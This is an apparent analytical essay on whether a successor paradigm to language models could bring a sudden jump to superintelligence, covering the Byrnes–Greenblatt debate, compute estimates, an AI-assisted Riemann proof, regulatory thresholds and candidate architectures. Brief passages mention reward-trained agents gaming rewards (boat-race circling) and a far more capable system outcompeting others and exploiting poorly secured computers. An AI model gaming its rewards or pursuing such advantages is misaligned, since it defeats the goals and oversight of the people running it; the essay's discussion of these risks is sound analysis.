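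Most results did not need a huge team of AI agents or an enormous amount of computation for each answer, though the proof about the zeta function came from a different procedure and may have needed far more. The improvement must therefore have come largely from training. More pre-training, more reinforcement learning or a new method could each have been responsible. More reinforcement learning is a plausible cause because proof-checking software could supply the automatic rewards for proofs that DeepSeek lacked when it trained R1, but this is a guess.

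### How steady progress can solve many problems at once

A wave of solutions doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose that the difficulty of *N* open problems follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *s*, and that an AI with ability *a* can solve every problem easier than *a*. The number within its reach is

$$S(a) = N\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Take 100 problems with an average difficulty of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and let ability rise by 10 points every six months:

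| Month | Ability | Problems within reach | Added in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | |
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 90 | 16 | 14 |
| 24 | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| 30 | 110 | 84 | 34 |
| 36 | 120 | 98 | 14 |

The AI improves at a constant rate, yet it solves 2 problems in the first year and 34 in the six months before month 24. People have already solved the easiest problems, and for a long time the remaining ones are too hard for the AI, so its progress doesn't show in the number it solves. That number rises quickly once the AI reaches the difficulty level of most of them.

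Gains are more sudden when the problems are closer together in difficulty. With a standard deviation of 5, the AI would solve 48 more problems between months 18 and 24, while with a standard deviation of 20 it would never solve more than 19 new ones in six months. A low success rate can also come just before a much higher one. If the difficulty of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were distributed like that of the problems in the table, a model that could solve 9% of them would need only 10 more points of ability to solve 37%.

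The number of results depends on effort as well as ability. A company can run a model on thousands of problems within weeks, so all the problems the model has just become able to solve may be solved at about the same time. Reports of security flaws rose in a similar way. METR's review of discoveries counted 6 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The review listed heavy spending on the search as one possible reason, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing flaws.

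The model may also help to explain why the seven records of better algorithms looked so different in August. A chess program can become slightly stronger and a training run slightly faster, so steady improvement is visible in the results. But a conjecture usually counts as either solved or unsolved, so an AI that gets most of the way to a proof adds nothing to the total.

The model doesn't prove that ability grew steadily in 2026. If ability had risen from 80 to 100 in a single step, the AI would have become able to solve 48 more problems at once, and an outside observer would still have seen a few solutions followed by many. The gradual build-up from Erdős problems to harder ones fits steady growth, but it also fits a moderate jump late in the year. To distinguish between these two possibilities, a company would have to give successive AI models the same problems and the same amount of computation,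 then publish all the successes and failures.

The two cases show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether someone has found a new paradigm. AI can produce decades' worth of results on an important measure without any known change in how it learns, so a sudden wave of achievements is poor evidence of one. A laboratory could also discover a better way of learning without announcing it, and outsiders might first see a score above the trend with the explanation withheld, as they did with Mythos Preview.

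## 2025 to 2026: the case that a far more efficient paradigm is still to come

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make future AI safe, expects a new paradigm to give very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that someone will discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and that a small group with a few chips could then turn it into superintelligence within two years. "Foom" is slang for a sudden rise in AI capability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that he doesn't assume language models will lead to superintelligence either, but he expects any successor to improve visibly for some time before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

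### The brain as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes starts by observing that a person can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without a more intelligent being assigning the tasks. AI in 2025 was nowhere near doing this alone. Since the human brain can do it, some algorithm can.

He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The genome that specifies the whole brain is small. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes points to how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and to how much people have invented since without any change to the brain's design. People can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot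 within hours, without a research project to adapt their brains to it. Byrnes expects a future AI design to be just as flexible, so developers would not need to adapt it to each new job.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could see, talk and do science, whereas existing simulations are toys. He concludes that researchers have not yet found an important learning algorithm, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

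The brain is strong evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that today's AI lacks its main ideas. One commenter on the essay cited Beren Millidge's claim that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But those alternatives also learn by predicting text, so they are weak evidence about systems that learn in another way.

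A new paradigm might also share much with the present one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind language models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and reasoning in 2024. The essay argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. If the new paradigm branches off from a recent point on this tree, developers could reuse much of what they already know. That would make it easier to reach, recognise and combine with existing models.

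Greenblatt objects that a simple idea can still take years to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of research to develop such models. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model. Byrnes replies that people tend to overestimate the brain's complexity, but Greenblatt maintains that the brain is more complex than a language model even counting only the parts that learn.

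### Why imitation matters

Byrnes believes language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or extend them. He doesn't defend this claim, though he does explain how he thinks language models differ from brains. The rest of his argument therefore describes what would happen if he is right.

Pre-training makes a language model more likely to produce a phrase in the contexts where it has seen that phrase. A person who hears something puzzling usually asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would do the same.

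Imitation gives language models impressive abilities early, because they can reproduce what people have already worked out. Companies can therefore sell each version while they work on the next. Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge also limits how far imitation can go. A system that learned as the cortex does would have to start from scratch, and for most of its development it would be worse than a language model and attract little money. To stand out, it would have to understand language and do useful intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it before that point.

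Byrnes's model for this is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more.

Greenblatt replies that developers could mix imitation into the new paradigm even if the brain uses little of it. Almost every method can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. If developers spent 10^26 operations training a brain-like system to imitate the best data, it would probably perform better, so useful but limited versions would appear earlier. Developers would have a commercial reason to try this.

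Byrnes thinks the mixture would do harm. He imagines a module in someone's brain that made her repeat whatever she had previously heard in the same situation, and he expects that it would hinder her understanding. He agrees that learning to predict what another person would say is helpful, but he considers that different. Greenblatt doesn't accept the comparison, because language models can apply what they learn from code to quite different tasks. He thinks what matters is whether developers can find some way to use human data, not whether the brain's own algorithm could use it directly.

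Nobody can test this until someone finds the missing algorithm, but the history of reasoning models supports Greenblatt's view. Reinforcement learning on checked answers first worked well because developers added it to a model that had already learned from text. Attempts to combine a new method with language models would all fail only if the two were unusually incompatible.

Byrnes compares language models to older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That differs from Byrnes's prediction that a small group with a few chips will suddenly produce a superintelligence in a world much like today's.

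### A single gaming chip

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need roughly one gaming computer's graphics chip, even for training. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22.

In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would take

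$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10\times10^{15}} = 2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

This is close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects the AI to need to go from random connections to adult ability.

Byrnes's estimate rests on his views about what the brain computes, and others get higher numbers. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Another doubted that counting operations was the right approach, because the brain is especially good at moving signals among its many connections. Byrnes also cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers as evidence that a new algorithm can change how much computation a task needs. The curves do show this, but neither design could match a person's ability to learn, so they don't show how little computation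 would be enough to match it.

Greenblatt expects the first successful versions to need enormous computers. He thinks someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some specific tasks. On the commenter's estimate of a lifetime, that would be 3 × 10^26 operations, 15 times as many as GPT-4 used. Matching the brain's efficiency would then take another six years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or three years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

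Byrnes expects this stage to be short. He thinks language models took many years to improve mainly because they rely on data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not. He also expects neuroscience to help, because once researchers understand in outline how the brain works, they could look for the remaining tricks in about 100,000 published papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

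Large data centres could also strengthen Byrnes's case. Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up a new method quickly if the computers built for language models were still available. Even a method that used 1,000 times more computation than necessary could then produce a powerful AI immediately, but only for an organisation with access to those computers, not for a group with ten chips.

### From first results to superintelligence

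Byrnes thinks superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything impressive that looks like a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market. His upper limit for the time between the two is two years, in which 15 people could do 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a single training run would produce both the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast that starts from language models.

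The resulting AI would still have things to learn. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has never encountered cryptocurrency. It might spend a day reading and experimenting, equivalent at its speed to months or years of human study, and end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

Byrnes expects so little remaining work mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He adds that there is plenty of room to improve on human ability, since developers could give an AI more neurons, run it faster, copy it, and combine what the copies learn. He also argues that progress would be slow only if some obstacle let the AI do impressive work but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

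This jump doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Many forecasts of fast progress rely on AI increasing optimization power, the effort that goes into improving AI. Byrnes relies instead on a better paradigm reducing recalcitrance, which is how hard AI is to improve. Suppose ten researchers face 1,000 person-years of work, enough to occupy them for a century. They could finish in a year if AI multiplied their effort a hundredfold, or without any help from AI if a better paradigm left only ten person-years of work. Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short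 period.

A commenter suggested that the remaining work could take much longer. Evolution builds brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain might contain something like 20 separate innovations. A few of them might produce a weak or very expensive AGI, and the others might take years to discover. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of them would probably do nothing that language models can't. Another commenter supported him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might get nothing to work until the last piece was in place.

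Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how much extra computation a brain-like AI would need to pass through the range of human ability. He measures playing strength in standard deviations, a unit of how widely players' abilities are spread, and assumes there are between 100,000 and a million players. In 25 hours of training, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with slightly less than three times the computation, which is equivalent to about 4 for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks progress within one training run is misleadingly fast, so he estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

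He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *s* standard deviations, then crossing this gap of 5.5 takes

$$10^{\,5.5/s}$$

times as much computation:

| Gain from each tenfold increase | Extra computation | Time if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24-fold | 1.4 years |
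| 2 standard deviations | 560-fold | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000-fold | 4.6 years |

Greenblatt's rounded estimate for Go is 30- to 300-fold. The last row uses the lower return he expects when AI reaches the level of top human experts more generally.

These figures support a gradual takeoff only if the early AI uses a large share of the available computing power. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough for human ability, a 300-fold increase takes only 3,000 chips, which a well-funded company could supply at once. But if Greenblatt is right that the first versions will need a giant cluster, a 300-fold increase would take years. They therefore disagree about the speed of takeoff largely because they disagree about how much computing power the first versions will need.

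In 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group built powerful AI. Byrnes predicted a slower jump, taking up to two years. Greenblatt gave a 10% chance of a less extreme jump, equal to at least two years of overall progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. Even this would be larger than any recent jump, since the initial jump from reasoning models was worth about one year at most. He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate the possibility.

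He also argued that the enormous investment in AI favoured the gradual view over the sudden view by about two to one, because only the gradual view had predicted it. This is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expected heavy investment in language models to continue and thinks it is going to the wrong paradigm.

### Language models as researchers

Byrnes predicted that language models would help people find the next paradigm only as tools, like Google or PyTorch (a popular programming toolkit for AI), and not as autonomous researchers. This prediction has held up badly in mathematics, where the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 release solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems, mostly from a single prompt.

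AI's role in AI research is less clear. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is much more than one would expect from an ordinary tool, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Language models have become more than tools for well-defined problems, but they don't yet run a whole research programme as a person can.

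Byrnes restated his view in July 2026, before the largest mathematical results, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). He argued that AlphaZero built its own knowledge of chess and Go in runs of up to 72 hours and passed everything people had learned over centuries, whereas language models absorb human knowledge through imitation and reinforcement learning then makes a relatively small adjustment. As evidence, he pointed out that people can still follow a reasoning model's written steps. Mathematicians can also usually understand an AI's proof with concepts they already have, while a teenager needs years of study to follow advanced number theory.

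Readers objected that a small adjustment can matter a great deal. One noted that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code, so a change in how a model reasons could contain little information but have large effects. Byrnes partly agreed. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would succeed once in 10^20 attempts. If training raises the chance to 95% at each step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes accepts that training can make this difference but wouldn't call the result a new way of reasoning, though the distinction hardly matters to someone who just needs the proof.

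In the same discussion, Byrnes said that language models still lack a human ability to "figure things out", especially over long periods, and that they always will. He admitted that he finds it hard to predict from this what future models will or won't do. He was confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that doesn't rule out a wide range of lesser achievements. His original example of founding and running a billion-dollar company alone is a better test, because failure would be easy to see.

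Byrnes says he is not sure it would matter to him if language models discovered the next paradigm, since his concern is what happens afterwards. But it would affect who develops the paradigm first, because a company with the best research models and large data centres would have an advantage over a small group with neither.

### What the Riemann proof suggests

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that somebody would already have found a better paradigm if one existed. He wrote that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that many proofs are hard to find but elegant once found. He answered the suggestion that companies would have solved the problem if they had spent billions on it by saying that they might have, but not necessarily. Alpöge and Claude solved it seventeen months later.

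The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the numbers at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some simple exceptions. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It was about 17 million lines long, with no paper to explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then worked with Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines. This version appeared five days after the original and is more than 200 times shorter.

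The length of the first version was therefore a poor guide to how complicated the idea is. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Automatically deleting unused code removed only about 8%, so most of the reduction came from rewriting the proof.

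*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and identifies one hard estimate as central. The estimate limits the size of certain sums over prime numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the limit, so no such zero can exist. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left of the line as well.

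Mathematicians can already present the last two parts briefly. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of the hard estimate. Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide reduces that estimate to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

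So far, this fits Greenblatt's picture better than Byrnes's. The proof depended on a great deal of earlier work, so mathematicians may not have been able to find it decades ago. By Byrnes's analogy, the next AI paradigm would also combine many existing ideas rather than depend on a single overlooked one. Mathematicians had only two weeks to study the proof by early December, so a simpler one may still emerge.

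According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge moved from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that this took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that AI could not have done it alone. His point supports Byrnes's view of language models as tools, although tools do not usually supply missing ideas. The proof also gives some support to Christiano's premise that heavily funded fields leave few large ideas unused, since it came soon after AI companies began competing to solve famous mathematical problems.

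Byrnes can point to how little warning there was. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of successful forecasters gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

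A weaker result did come first, as Greenblatt would expect, but it gave people little time to react. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that AI had already shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line, improving on the bound of 1/2 known since the nineteenth century. OpenAI published that result only about six weeks before the full proof. The person who asked Aaronson about it at dinner, the night before the proof was announced, still suggested that a proof was several years off.

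### Preparing for a paradigm that looks irrelevant

If Byrnes is right, superintelligence could arrive before its developers finish testing the new method, let alone sell it. Computing would cost them little, so they would have no urgent reason to release a product, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. In Byrnes's central scenario, the public has better language models than today's but sees no economic upheaval before the decisive system appears.

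People would then have to do the safety work while the paradigm still looked like a minor research topic. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, which has a few commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters but attracts little attention. He wants researchers to work out in advance how to give such an AI safe goals and test it in isolation. He thinks they can start by studying the brain.

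Byrnes argues that waiting for the new AI to help with safety research would be risky, because by the time it could contribute, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe. Tests of its abilities could also mislead, because a system that keeps learning might later work out something it failed to understand during a test.

Greenblatt's view leaves more time to prepare. He expected takeoff to last roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Researchers could study weaker versions during that time, and language models might help them.

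Christiano has argued that safe AI could reduce the danger by using up opportunities that a dangerous AI might otherwise exploit, such as poorly secured computers. Byrnes doubts this would work after a sudden jump. Even if mediocre AGIs had been spreading around the world for five years, he argues, a far more capable system could still outcompete them. He thinks only extremely gradual progress would prevent this.

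Laws that identify dangerous models by the computation used to train them could miss such a system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. These thresholds are far above Byrnes's estimate:

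| Threshold or estimate | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10^22 |
| A commenter's estimate of a human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 |
| California threshold | 10^26 |
| Greenblatt's inefficient early version, using that lifetime estimate | 3 × 10^26 |

Byrnes's system would use 1/500 of the EU's computation threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable, but it would first have to know about the model. California's most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small group would escape those too.

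The thresholds would work better in Greenblatt's scenario, at least at first. An early version that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would exceed both. If efficiency then improved tenfold each year, developers could train an equally capable AI below the California threshold after about six months and below the EU's after about 18.

Thresholds low enough to cover Byrnes's system would also cover a lot of ordinary research. At the price the commenter gave for 2025, 2 × 10^22 operations would cost about $13,000. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 30 times as many operations on R1's reasoning training alone. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so he thinks knowing where the large data centres are and what they run would help only slightly.

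The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms. A draft international agreement that MIRI published in 2025 would limit some kinds of AI research as well as large training runs. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to control the research that worries him most, in which people experiment with small models and publish the results. He doubts governments would ever keep papers about toy models secret, as they can with nuclear designs. He also cites an earlier US attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm, which failed to stop it from spreading and which he says the courts found unconstitutional.

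Regulators would also have trouble deciding which research to restrict. Byrnes notes that many people working on alternatives to language models say their work makes AI more controllable, robust or interpretable. He thinks most of them are sincere, but they could win support from campaigners who object to language models and so speed up the development of something more dangerous. A rule against one kind of model would not solve this problem.

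A group that made the discovery first could keep the algorithm secret and use its lead to proceed slowly. Byrnes thinks this might gain months but not years. Publishing the algorithm would let others race ahead, but keeping it secret would have a serious drawback, because most safety researchers couldn't study it and the public couldn't judge the risk.

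## 2026: the search for a successor and forecasts of when it will arrive

Byrnes expects the successor to language models to learn the way the brain does. Other researchers have different ideas, and many now have the money to test them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by then, and little else was known about it.

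Other laboratories have said more about what they want to change. A method that needs a new kind of data would probably improve over several years, but developers could scale up a method much faster if it works with existing data and chips.

### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the AI's own actions. Some world models generate video, which means predicting every pixel. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a compressed summary that leaves out unimportant detail.

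LeCun is a co-author of a small example, described by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. One network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, *z*. Another takes the current list and an action and predicts the next list, *ẑ*. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. With this term alone, the encoder could make every prediction right by giving every image the same numbers, which would be useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the lists of numbers for different images, *Z*, to spread out in a bell curve, and λ sets how much this term counts. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions, and looks for one that ends close to the goal. It carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

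The model has 15 million parameters, and one chip can train it in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on large pre-trained vision networks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot, plans each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that predicts video pixels.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) added a component that suggests plausible actions, so that the planner doesn't have to start from random ones. The new model succeeded in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four of the tasks, when the goal was moved 100 steps away, the new model succeeded in 46.2% of attempts and LeWorldModel in 10.9%. This was a large improvement in seven months, though the new model still failed more than half the time on distant goals.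 The added component learned which actions to suggest from recorded behaviour, some of it by experts, which gives some support to Greenblatt's view that developers can improve a new method by adding imitation.

These experiments compare world models with one another on tasks such as pushing a block, so they don't show whether world models could do what language models do. A comparison between the two appeared on 29 October 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (Cadot, 2026), an article in the French outlet Numerama, reports LeCun and Randall Balestriero's finding that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 660-fold saving in computation would equal just under three years of progress. But a model 660 times smaller may not take 660 times less computation to train, and its advantage may not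 extend to tasks such as writing software.

Language models may also form world models of their own. The AI news outlet Transformer describes evidence for and against this in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. But models trained to give almost perfect driving directions in New York had internal maps that contained impossible streets.

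Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. To improve as much as GPT-3 did, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Some companies already pay people to film their housework with head-mounted cameras. A general world model would therefore probably improve over years as companies collected the data, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

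### Learning without human text

Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the mathematics of one way to do this, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. A system estimates the value *V* of each situation *s* and updates its estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *r* is any immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, γ sets how much later rewards count, and η sets the size of the update. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 40%, then makes a move and estimates 70% from the new position. With no immediate reward, γ = 1 and η = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position from 40% to 43%. The program makes this update before the game ends, whereas DeepSeek's R1 could learn from an answer only after finishing it and having a program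 check it.

The best-known evidence for this approach comes from games. AlphaZero, which Silver helped develop, beat the leading chess program Stockfish after about nine hours of training that used no human games. In April 2026 Silver raised more than $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue reinforcement learning without imitation. Transformer reported that the company had no product yet and probably would not have one for some time.

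Games offer unlimited practice and a clear winner. Experience is much harder to get elsewhere, and AI still needs a great deal of it. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours. If a new method still needed that much practice, it would progress only as fast as people could build realistic simulations.

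A system that learned without human text might also be harder to make safe. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, notes that language models pick up roughly normal human values from what people have written. A system that learns only from rewards may find unwanted ways to earn them. In an early OpenAI experiment, AI agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

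### Program search

François Chollet thinks AI needs to combine small programs into new ones. In program search, a computer looks for a short program that turns each example's input into the right output, then runs it on a new input. A few examples can be enough, because a short program that fits all of them probably follows the rule behind them.

The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million programs with five steps and about 10 trillion with ten. A neural network could guide the search by suggesting likely operations. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain, though the right one might not be among them.

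Simple program searches did far better than ordinary language models on the ARC-AGI puzzles until OpenAI's o3 overtook the searches. Program search therefore had an advantage on unfamiliar rules, but reasoning training was enough to remove it.

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, wants to combine language models with explicit concepts and rules. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's journalists gave it the same problem, so the example doesn't show that the new approach was necessary.

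### Continual learning

Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and once thought the technique might bring AGI in 2025. He changed his mind because models kept improving on tests without becoming equally reliable at real work, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). He now thinks their main weakness is that they stop learning once developers release them. He and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pre-training of Google's Gemini, have founded Core Automation to develop an architecture that keeps learning.

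A model loses what it learned in its context window when the session ends, and retraining its weights takes a lot of data and may damage older skills. Tworek wants to build a learning procedure into the network so that it can learn from a few examples and retain what it learned.

Anil sees another limitation in the transformer. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, usually a few dozen to about a hundred, before the model must produce a token. Writing out its reasoning gives the model more steps, but only one token at a time. Tworek and Anil don't think a successor has to discard the transformer completely, so it could share many parts with existing models.

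Experience with repeated retraining shows the difficulty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed it with three AI researchers in a September 2026 episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, summarises the episode. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described a programming model whose developers test an updated version every five hours and release it only if it has improved. But models that receive many small updates for a single customer or task begin to lose general skills after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

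World models could also learn while in use. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed by LeCun and others, that adapts while it plans if the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. Clark reports that a start-up called Noeri has raised $110 million for continual learning. The company wants organisations to have many small models that keep learning from their own data.

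The researchers on Patel's podcast expected developers to release new models weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. AI could therefore acquire this ability gradually rather than through a single breakthrough.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested why its effects might still be sudden. A colleague who needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of each task, instead of five or ten, would be useless. If developers cut the number needed threefold each year, going from 1,000 to 10 would take just over four years, but most of the benefit might come near the end. But a company that runs thousands of copies of a model could collect 1,000 demonstrations of a common task in a day. A model that learns slowly could therefore be useful for common tasks long before it could learn rare ones.

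### How long the wait might be

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has tried to estimate when a new paradigm will arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. It treats the present as a random moment between two discoveries. Suppose the last one was *a* years ago. A wait of more than *t* further years means that the whole gap is longer than *a* + *t*, so the part that has already passed is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of it. If that fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then

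$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median wait is *a* years. The chance of a discovery reaches 25% after *a*/3 years. Alexander applied the rule to the transformer and to deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He also lists reasoning as a landmark, and including it changes the answer greatly:

| Last large idea | Years ago | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance within 3 years |
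|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

Alexander concludes from the first two rows that people who think AGI needs another idea this large should assign at least a 25% chance to somebody finding it within three to five years. He argues that they therefore can't treat AGI as a distant problem.

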